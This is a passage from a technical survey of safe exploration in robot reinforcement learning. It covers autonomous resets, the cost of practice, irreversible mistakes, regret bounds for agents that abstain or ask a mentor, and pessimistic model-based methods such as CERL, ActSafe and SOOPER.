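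In *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie et al., 2026), AI coding agents write the programs that reset the scene and check for success. One reset program finds a graphics card, pulls it out of its socket and moves it to a waiting position. People give feedback while the agents write these programs. The agents then improve the robots' policies by themselves, on up to eight stations with two arms each. The resulting policies succeeded 99% of the time on tasks such as inserting pins, with up to eight retries allowed.

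The safety measures are mostly conventional engineering. If a robot crosses fixed limits on its movement, the attempt ends and the program resets the scene. The grippers' force is limited, so a bad contact stalls the robot instead of damaging it. People therefore do much of their work in advance, when they design the system. Xiao and colleagues report success rates and training times but not how often somebody had to repair a scene, so it is hard to tell how much human help the robots still needed.

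### What each attempt costs

Practice takes time and wears out the robot even when nobody has to help. In *Practice Is Not Free*, Telrandhe and Sharma (2026) recorded the time, joint movement and human help for every attempt by a hobby robot arm. One policy moved a cube into a tray and another moved it back, so each reset the scene for the other.

They compared two rules for when the arm should call a person. Under the first, it called only when it could no longer reach the cube. Under the second, it also called after two failures in a row, much like the limit of $N$ attempts in Leave No Trace.

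| | Keep trying | Call after two failures |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 47 | 32 |
| Success rate | 79% | 66% |
| Human interventions | 5 | 6 |
| Robot time per success | 50 seconds | 57 seconds |
| Human time per success | 2.3 seconds | 10.4 seconds |

This is a very small study, with one arm, one cube, five sessions and 51 minutes of robot time. The differences in success rate and in the share of time lost to failures were not statistically significant. The 11 interventions include setting up the cube at the start of sessions. Most of the extra human time under the second rule came from the arm knocking the cube out of reach, not from the rule itself, and one such repair took 130 seconds.

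Failures in the records showed no sign of coming in streaks, which may explain why calling for help after two failures saved no robot time. After a failed attempt to put the cube in the tray, the next such attempt succeeded 8 times out of 13, close to the overall rate of 28 out of 47. A retry limit should be more useful when an agent is stuck, like the running robot at the bottom of the cliff.

Telrandhe and Sharma propose that a robot should choose what to practise by weighing the expected improvement against the cost:

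$$\text{gain} - (\lambda_t\,t + \lambda_d\,d + \lambda_h\,h)$$

Here $t$ is robot time, $d$ is joint movement, $h$ is the number of human interventions, and each $\lambda$ is a weight. This rule has not yet been run on the robot. The two policies did not learn during the sessions, so the study measures the time, movement and interventions that attempts require, but not what a robot gains from them.

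Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats all manual resets as equally bad, although breaking a wine glass, for example, is worse than pushing a block out of reach. Penalties that vary with the harm done could address this weakness, but somebody would still have to decide how large each one should be.

### When undoing an action is not enough

A robot can return to its starting state after doing harm. If the delivery robot knocks over a pedestrian and drives back to the depot, its reset policy earns full reward. The reset reward for the robot on the cliff depended on its distance from the start, whether it was upright and how much effort it used, so it did not include damage to anything else. Han and colleagues also point out that returning the robot to the same pose may not restore the condition of the objects or the temperature of the motors. The designer could require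 the robot to restore more things, but would have to know which ones matter. Penalties for lost reachability only partly avoid this problem.

Some useful actions also cannot be undone. In one of Eysenbach and colleagues' gridworlds, two goals gave the same reward, but the agent could leave only one of them. The reset policy correctly kept the agent away from the other. If that had been the only goal, the reset policy would have prevented the agent from doing its task. Xie and colleagues assume that the best policy stays among reversible states, and Fang and colleagues chose tasks that come in reversible pairs. One of Xiao and colleagues' robots cuts a zip tie, which no reset program can put back together, so each new attempt needs a fresh one. The delivery robot could practise by dropping off a parcel and picking it up again, but in real use it has to leave the parcel with the customer, so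 the designer would need to make an exception for that step.

Rare dangers are also hard to block with a threshold. The delivery robot gets back from 99% of its short trips, so the reset policy's Q-value for the short route is 0.99, and a threshold of 0.4 would never block it. Blocking the short route would take a threshold above 0.99, but the program would then block the long route too unless the reset policy were more than 99% reliable there.

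The robot also has to fall before its reset policy can learn that the short route isn't completely safe. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that their agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state or a similar one. Thananjeyan and colleagues avoid some of these accidents by recording violations in advance, and Daneshmand and colleagues by supplying a recovery controller and a safe region. Both methods require the designer to know something about the danger before the robot starts to learn.

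## Cautious exploration and the limits of learning alone

An agent that can't undo its mistakes has to recognize danger before it acts, and it may not be able to learn how from its own experience. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two actions and has tried neither. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't observe anything that distinguishes them.

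### Why the agent can only guess

Suppose Heaven gives a reward of 1 per step, Hell gives 0, and the run lasts $T$ steps. Imagine two worlds that differ only in which action leads to Heaven. The agent has seen nothing that distinguishes them, so it takes the first action with the same probability $p$ in both. It ends up in Hell with probability $1-p$ in one world and $p$ in the other, and at least one of these probabilities is 0.5 or more.

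*Regret* is the reward an agent loses by comparison with a reference policy, which here is the best one. A wrong choice costs $T-1$, so in at least one of the two worlds

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{regret}] \ge \frac{T-1}{2}$$

Theorists usually want regret to grow more slowly than $T$, so that the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. Here it stays at about 0.5, however long the run and whatever algorithm the agent uses.

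Changing the reward doesn't help. A designer who knew which action led to Hell could penalize or block it, but then there would be no problem to solve. If the designer only penalizes being in Hell, the agent first receives the penalty after it gets there. A safety critic can't help because it has no data about either action.

Any guarantee therefore needs a further assumption. Plaut and colleagues, and Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, sort earlier work by the assumption it makes:

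- Mistakes are recoverable. Most theory assumes regular resets, or that the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent can then try everything, because later gains make up for early losses. Some proofs compare the agent with the reference policy only from the state the agent is already in. By that standard an agent in Hell is doing perfectly well, since all its remaining actions are equally good.
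- The agent has prior knowledge. It may know exactly which actions break the rules, as a shield does, or it may start with a policy that is already safe.
- The agent can get help from a mentor who knows which actions are safe.
- The agent has a safe fallback, such as doing nothing. Proofs of this kind often also assume that one violation can cost only a limited amount, and that the fallback stays within the safety limit by a known margin. The agent can then use up that margin on experiments.

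### An agent that can decline to act

Liaw and Plaut study what an agent can learn without a mentor if it can always decline safely. In each round, the agent observes an input $x$, a list of $n$ numbers that describe its situation. It can *abstain*, for a reward of 0, or *commit* by running a policy it learned earlier. Committing earns $r(x)$, which is at most 1 but has no lower limit. If the agent abstains, it doesn't learn what it would have earned by committing.

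The origin, where every number is zero, represents conditions in which the old policy works well, so $r(0)$ is positive. The distance $\|x\|$ from the origin measures how unfamiliar the situation is. Similar inputs must have similar rewards:

$$|r(x) - r(x')| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$$

Suppose the delivery robot learned to drive in mild weather, where a day's deliveries earn a reward of 1, and let $x$ be the number of degrees between today's temperature and the temperature it learned in. If $L$ is 0.1, the robot will earn at least 0.5 when $x$ is 5, but when $x$ is 100, its reward could be anywhere from −9 to 1.

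Liaw and Plaut first prove that some caution is necessary. They assume the inputs are drawn independently from a distribution whose average distance from the origin is infinite. Extreme inputs are rare in such a distribution, but they are far enough from the origin to dominate the average. There is then a reward function for which any agent that always commits in the first round has infinite expected regret.

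The proof uses $r(x) = 1 - L\|x\|$. Abstaining would have earned 0, so the regret from the first round is at least $L\|x\| - 1$, which is infinite on average. The result still holds if the agent first abstains for a fixed number of rounds, or commits with a fixed probability without looking at the input. Standard algorithms for this kind of problem start by trying every action at least once, so they fail in this way.

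Their second theorem shows that caution isn't always enough. Suppose every input in a run of $T$ rounds is at a distance of exactly $T$ from the origin. Compare a world where committing always earns 1 with a world where it earns $1 - L\|x\|$, which is $1 - LT$ for these inputs. Both rewards satisfy the assumptions and agree at the origin. The agent observes the same things in both worlds until it commits, so its chance of ever committing is the same in both.

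This setup is the Heaven or Hell problem with the added option of entering neither. An algorithm that never commits loses $T$ in the first world, and one that commits even once loses at least $LT - 1$ in the second. Its expected regret, averaged over the two worlds, is therefore at least the smaller of $T/2$ and $(LT-1)/2$. Both bounds grow linearly with $T$, so no algorithm can guarantee that its average regret per round shrinks to zero.

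### Learning only where mistakes are affordable

Between these two extremes, an agent can learn by experimenting only in fairly familiar situations. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw a trusted region around the origin with a radius of $\ln T$, and divide it into small cubes with sides of $w = T^{-1/(n+2)}$.
2. If an input falls outside the region, abstain.
3. If it falls inside, look up the average reward $\hat\mu$ from earlier commitments in the same cube. Abstain if $\hat\mu + \gamma + L\sqrt{n}\,w < 0$, where $\gamma$ allows for chance and shrinks as the cube collects more data.
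4. Otherwise commit, and record the reward.

The last term in the test allows for differences between inputs in the same cube. The agent therefore stops committing in a cube only when the evidence shows that committing there is harmful. Until then it keeps trying, even after losing reward there several times. The choice of region makes the agent cautious by limiting how bad each mistake can be. In a run of a million rounds the radius is about 13.8, so with $L$ at 0.1 the robot can lose no more than about 1.4 in reward from a single mistake.

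Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the expected regret is at most about

$$T^{(n+1)/(n+2)} + q\,T$$

where $q$ is the probability that an input is at least $\ln T$ from the origin. The first term is the price of learning inside the region, and the second is the reward the agent may miss by abstaining outside it. For any fixed distribution of inputs, that probability tends to zero as $T$ grows, so the average loss per round does too. In the second theorem every input lies outside the region, and the bound correctly gives no such promise.

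The guarantee weakens quickly as the input gains dimensions. In a million rounds, the agent has about 2,800 cubes to learn about if the input is a single number, but about 44 million, far more than the number of rounds, if the input is three numbers. Ignoring constants and logarithms, reducing the average loss per round to 0.1 takes $10^{n+2}$ rounds, which is a thousand with one number and a trillion with ten, and a camera image contains thousands of numbers.

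Liaw and Plaut compared their cautious algorithm with a standard one that explores without regard to distance, using simulations with one-number inputs and up to 500,000 rounds. When committing always earned 1, both did well. When it earned $1-|x|$, the standard algorithm did well if extreme inputs were rare but had enormous losses if they were common. The cautious algorithm did well in every case. So the extra caution matters only when an agent is likely to meet situations very different from those it knows.

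The agent must be given $L$ and the noise level in advance, and abstaining has to be safe. The delivery robot can stay in the depot, but a moving car can't stop choosing actions. Liaw and Plaut also acknowledge that no loss in their model is catastrophic for every $T$. A loss of 1,000 ruins a run of 1,000 rounds but hardly matters in a run of a billion. The proof therefore covers large losses better than outcomes that must not happen even once.

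### Asking a mentor

With a mentor, the agent can aim for a stricter standard. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) treats each step as having some probability of avoiding catastrophe and multiplies these probabilities over the whole run. An agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe for 1,000 steps. The paper therefore requires the agent's total risk beyond the mentor's to approach zero as runs get longer.

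A mentor alone isn't enough for an agent to avoid catastrophe while asking for help less and less often. There is a proof that, in the worst case, the agent either keeps asking at a steady rate or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The mentor's policy also has to be simple enough for the agent to learn from examples.

Plaut and colleagues extended this work in 2025 to agents that also have to earn reward, in an MDP where actions can have permanent effects and nobody resets the world. Their proof makes several assumptions:

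- The mentor answers every question by showing what they would do in the current state. They don't have to be perfect, because the proof compares the agent with the mentor.
- The agent knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and the class is simple enough to learn.
- Advice carries over to similar states. If the agent follows advice the mentor gave in a state at distance $\|s-s'\|$, the probabilities of what happens next differ by at most $L\|s-s'\|$ from those under the mentor's action.
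- The agent observes the state completely and can measure exactly how far it is from earlier states.

At each step, a learning algorithm predicts the mentor's action. The agent then checks whether the mentor has shown it this action in a state within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of the current one. If so, it takes the action; otherwise, it asks the mentor, copies the answer and stores it. It also occasionally asks at random to keep improving its predictions. The agent never observes a reward, so it doesn't have to experience harm to learn.

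The safety proof multiplies the number of wrong predictions by the harm each can do. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent makes about $T^{1/(2n+2)}$ wrong predictions. When it acts on one of them, the mentor has approved the same action in a state at most $\varepsilon$ away, so the extra risk is at most $L\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = T^{-1/(n+1)}$, the total extra risk is about

$$T^{\frac{1}{2n+2}} \times L\,T^{-\frac{1}{n+1}} = L\,T^{-\frac{1}{2n+2}}$$

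This risk approaches zero as $T$ grows. An irreversible mistake can reduce the agent's reward by up to $T$, so its regret is at most about $T$ times this risk, or $L\,T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. The number of questions grows with the same power of $T$. Both grow more slowly than $T$, so the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while it asks less and less often.

### What the mentor buys

The table compares the two guarantees, leaving out constants and logarithms.

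| | Agent that can abstain | Agent that can ask |
|---|---|---|
| In an unfamiliar situation | Does nothing, for a reward of 0 | Copies the mentor |
| Effects of an action | End with the round | May be permanent |
| What it learns from | Its own gains and losses | The mentor's actions |
| Reference for regret | The better choice in each round | The mentor's policy |
| Regret | $T^{(n+1)/(n+2)}$, plus rewards missed by abstaining far from the origin | $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ |
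| Questions | None | $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ |

The mentor lets the agent learn about a dangerous action without trying it, and about situations that an abstaining agent would always avoid. An agent facing Heaven or Hell asks the mentor at the first step. The mentor also lets the agent handle permanent effects, where one mistake affects every later reward.

The mentor doesn't make the agent learn faster. The mentored agent's regret has a larger exponent than the abstaining agent's, although its problem is also harder. With one dimension, and again ignoring constants, it would ask for help on about 10% of steps in a run of 10,000. With ten dimensions, reaching that rate would take a run of $10^{22}$ steps. The bound on questions also grows with the range of states the agent visits, so an agent that keeps expanding that range may have to keep asking.

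Even so, this proof improves on earlier ones because it allows for infinitely many states. According to Plaut and colleagues, the two previous regret guarantees for agents that have a mentor and whose actions can have permanent effects covered only a finite number of states, where the agent can eventually ask the mentor about every one.

The assumption about distance is probably the hardest to meet. Wet pavement and black ice can look almost identical to a camera, but advice for driving on wet pavement is dangerous on ice. If the robot measures distance by comparing images, it won't ask for help when it reaches the ice. A person who checks every action might still notice the problem, but a mentor who waits for questions won't have the chance. Plaut and colleagues compare their assumption to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built. They also say their algorithm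 isn't ready for practical use, partly because it takes too much computing.

### Being pessimistic about a learned model

Practical methods mostly rely on prior knowledge instead. The agent starts with a rough model of how the world responds to its actions, improves it with experience, and keeps track of where it might be wrong. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of models that fit everything the agent has seen so far. A policy $\pi$ is acceptable only if it would stay within the cost budget $d$ under all of them:

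$$\max_{f \in \mathcal{F}} J_C(\pi, f) \le d$$

Suppose the delivery robot has a budget of 0.002 falls per trip and five models of the streets. For a new route, four of them predict 0.001 falls per trip and the fifth predicts 0.004. The average is 0.0016, which is within the budget, but a pessimistic robot rejects the route because of the fifth model.

The robot can still collect data on nearby routes that pass the test. If the data shows that the fifth model is wrong, the robot discards that model and the new route becomes acceptable. In this way the robot expands outwards from a region it knows to be safe, without entering one that might be unsafe.

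*Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization* (As, Krause and Sukhija, 2024) applied this pessimism to robots that see only camera images. Its agent, CERL, learns several neural-network models and judges each policy by the model that predicts the most harm. It also adds to its objective a term that discourages the policy from getting close to the limit.

On three simulated navigation tasks, CERL was the only method that kept within its budget throughout training. CPO and LAMBDA, an earlier method that also learns a model, took about 1.5 million steps (1,500 episodes) to come within budget. At the end of training, LAMBDA earned slightly more reward than CERL on one task. The guarantee for CERL's optimizer assumes a safe starting policy and smooth dynamics, among other things, and As and colleagues say these conditions are hard to check in practice.

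CERL doesn't deliberately expand its safe region, and an agent that only pursues reward may never collect the data it needs to approve a better policy. *ActSafe* (As et al., 2024) therefore has the agent plan as if any uncertainty about how the world works will turn out in its favour, which encourages it to investigate, while still requiring it to satisfy the safety limit in the worst case. The paper proves that, under regularity assumptions on the dynamics and the constraints, the agent stays safe while it learns and finds a nearly optimal policy in finite time.

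ActSafe ignores reward during its initial exploration phase, so it can perform arbitrarily badly on the task until that phase ends. Two methods from 2026 try to explore while doing the task.

### Starting from a safe policy

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, a method that starts with a *policy prior*, a cautious policy that is safe but not very good, and improves on it in the real world. Engineers can train the prior in a simulator or on recorded data, so its early mistakes harm nobody.

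Before each action, the program adds the cost so far in the episode to a cautious prediction of the cost still to come:

$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t\, Q_C(s_t, a_t) < d$$

$Q_C$ is the expected cost if the agent takes the proposed action and then follows the prior, plus a penalty where the model is uncertain. If the total is below the budget, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise, the prior chooses the action.

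Suppose the budget is 1, the cost so far is 0.4, and the predicted further cost is 0.3. With an uncertainty surcharge of 0.4, the total is 1.1 and the prior takes over. Once more data reduces the surcharge to 0.2, the total is 0.9 and the agent can take the same action.

The new policy practises inside the learned model, where it can try dangerous actions freely. A practice run ends whenever the prior would take over, and the agent receives a reward equal to a cautious estimate of what the prior would have earned from there. The earlier method of Wagener and colleagues, which similarly replaced unsafe actions, gave the agent a fixed penalty instead. The SOOPER agent learns to avoid a takeover only if it can do better than the prior. It also gets a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain, so it explores while pursuing reward.

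Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. They also prove that the total regret over $N$ episodes is at most on the order of $\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N}$, where $\Gamma$ measures how much there is to learn about the dynamics. If $\Gamma$ grows slowly enough, the average regret per episode approaches zero.

SOOPER stayed within the limit throughout training on five simulated tasks, starting each time from a prior trained in a version of the task with different dynamics. On each task it earned at least about as much reward as any competing method that also stayed within the limit. The competing methods included Wagener and colleagues' method and two standard ways of training under a budget, all starting from the same prior. In a further test, with a prior learned from 2 million recorded steps of a navigation task, SOOPER beat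 all the competitors while staying within the limit.

The most convincing test used a real remote-controlled car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. The car makes 60 decisions per second, and delays in its controls and sensors make it hard to drive. With a prior trained in a simulator, SOOPER roughly doubled the reward and satisfied the safety constraint throughout learning in all five runs.

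### How wrong the simulator may be

These results hold only if the simulator's error stays within a known limit. Wendl and colleagues assume such a limit at every state and action, and the prior has to be safe for every world within it. If a simulator gives the pavement a friction of 0.6 and the engineers allow for an error of 0.2, the delivery robot's prior has to be safe at any friction from 0.4 to 0.8, but the proof does not cover ice with a friction of 0.1. If the engineers allow for a much larger error, there may be no useful policy that is safe in every case.

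The proof also assumes that, from any state, the prior's expected cost is no higher than that of the best policy within the budget. This is demanding because the new policy may take the robot to states the prior has never visited, and the prior must be able to take over there.

### Checking each sampled model

A penalty for uncertainty is easy to compute, but it can make the agent more cautious than necessary. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead draws several complete models at random and requires the policy to satisfy the limit, with a small safety margin, in each of them. If at least one sampled model is close to the real world, a policy that is safe in all of them is also safe in reality.

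The number of samples needed depends on the probability $p$ that each one is close enough. If $p$ is 0.01, the agent needs 299 samples for a 95% chance that at least one is close, by the same formula as for the delivery robot's falls. But the proof's lower limit on $p$ shrinks exponentially with the number of state variables. If each of seven variables independently had a 10% chance of being close, $p$ would be one in 10 million, and the agent would need about 30 million samples.

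Vignola and colleagues used 30 samples in their simulations and 5 neural networks on a real car, and they note that the proofs don't cover the neural-network version. On two simulated balancing tasks, the version in their main tests had no violations and came close to the best possible reward, while a version that checked only the average model broke the limit on both. On one of the tasks, the new method also reached a good policy sooner than ActSafe did after three or five episodes of pure exploration.

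One approach to cautious exploration requires the agent to learn a minimum amount instead of giving it a bonus for exploring. Each policy must visit enough uncertain places for the agent to learn that amount, and learning ends when no acceptable policy meets this requirement. If the most rewarding policy already does, the agent follows it.

For the real car, they first recorded 25,000 steps of a safe but mediocre policy, or about seven minutes of driving at 60 steps per second. The car then learned for 75 episodes in each of three runs, improving on its starting policy and staying within the budget. A version that used only the average prediction had higher costs. Wendl and colleagues used the same kind of car and task, and the two research teams share members, so the hardware evidence for both methods comes from one setting.

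Starting from a safe policy also limits what the agent can find. Vignola and colleagues guarantee a policy that is nearly optimal only among those the agent can reach through a continuous series of safe policies. Suppose the delivery robot can cross a gap safely at low speed or at high speed, but falls at any speed in between. A robot that starts slowly and speeds up a little at a time will never discover that the high speed is safe.

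Both proofs limit the average cost per episode, so they don't rule out a single severe accident. For Vignola and colleagues' car, the cost was the energy lost in collisions, and the budget deliberately allowed light contact with the tyres. Both methods also need a reset after every episode, which Vignola and colleagues say is difficult to arrange in practice. A learned reset policy might do this, but neither proof covers the harm it could cause while returning the agent to its starting state.
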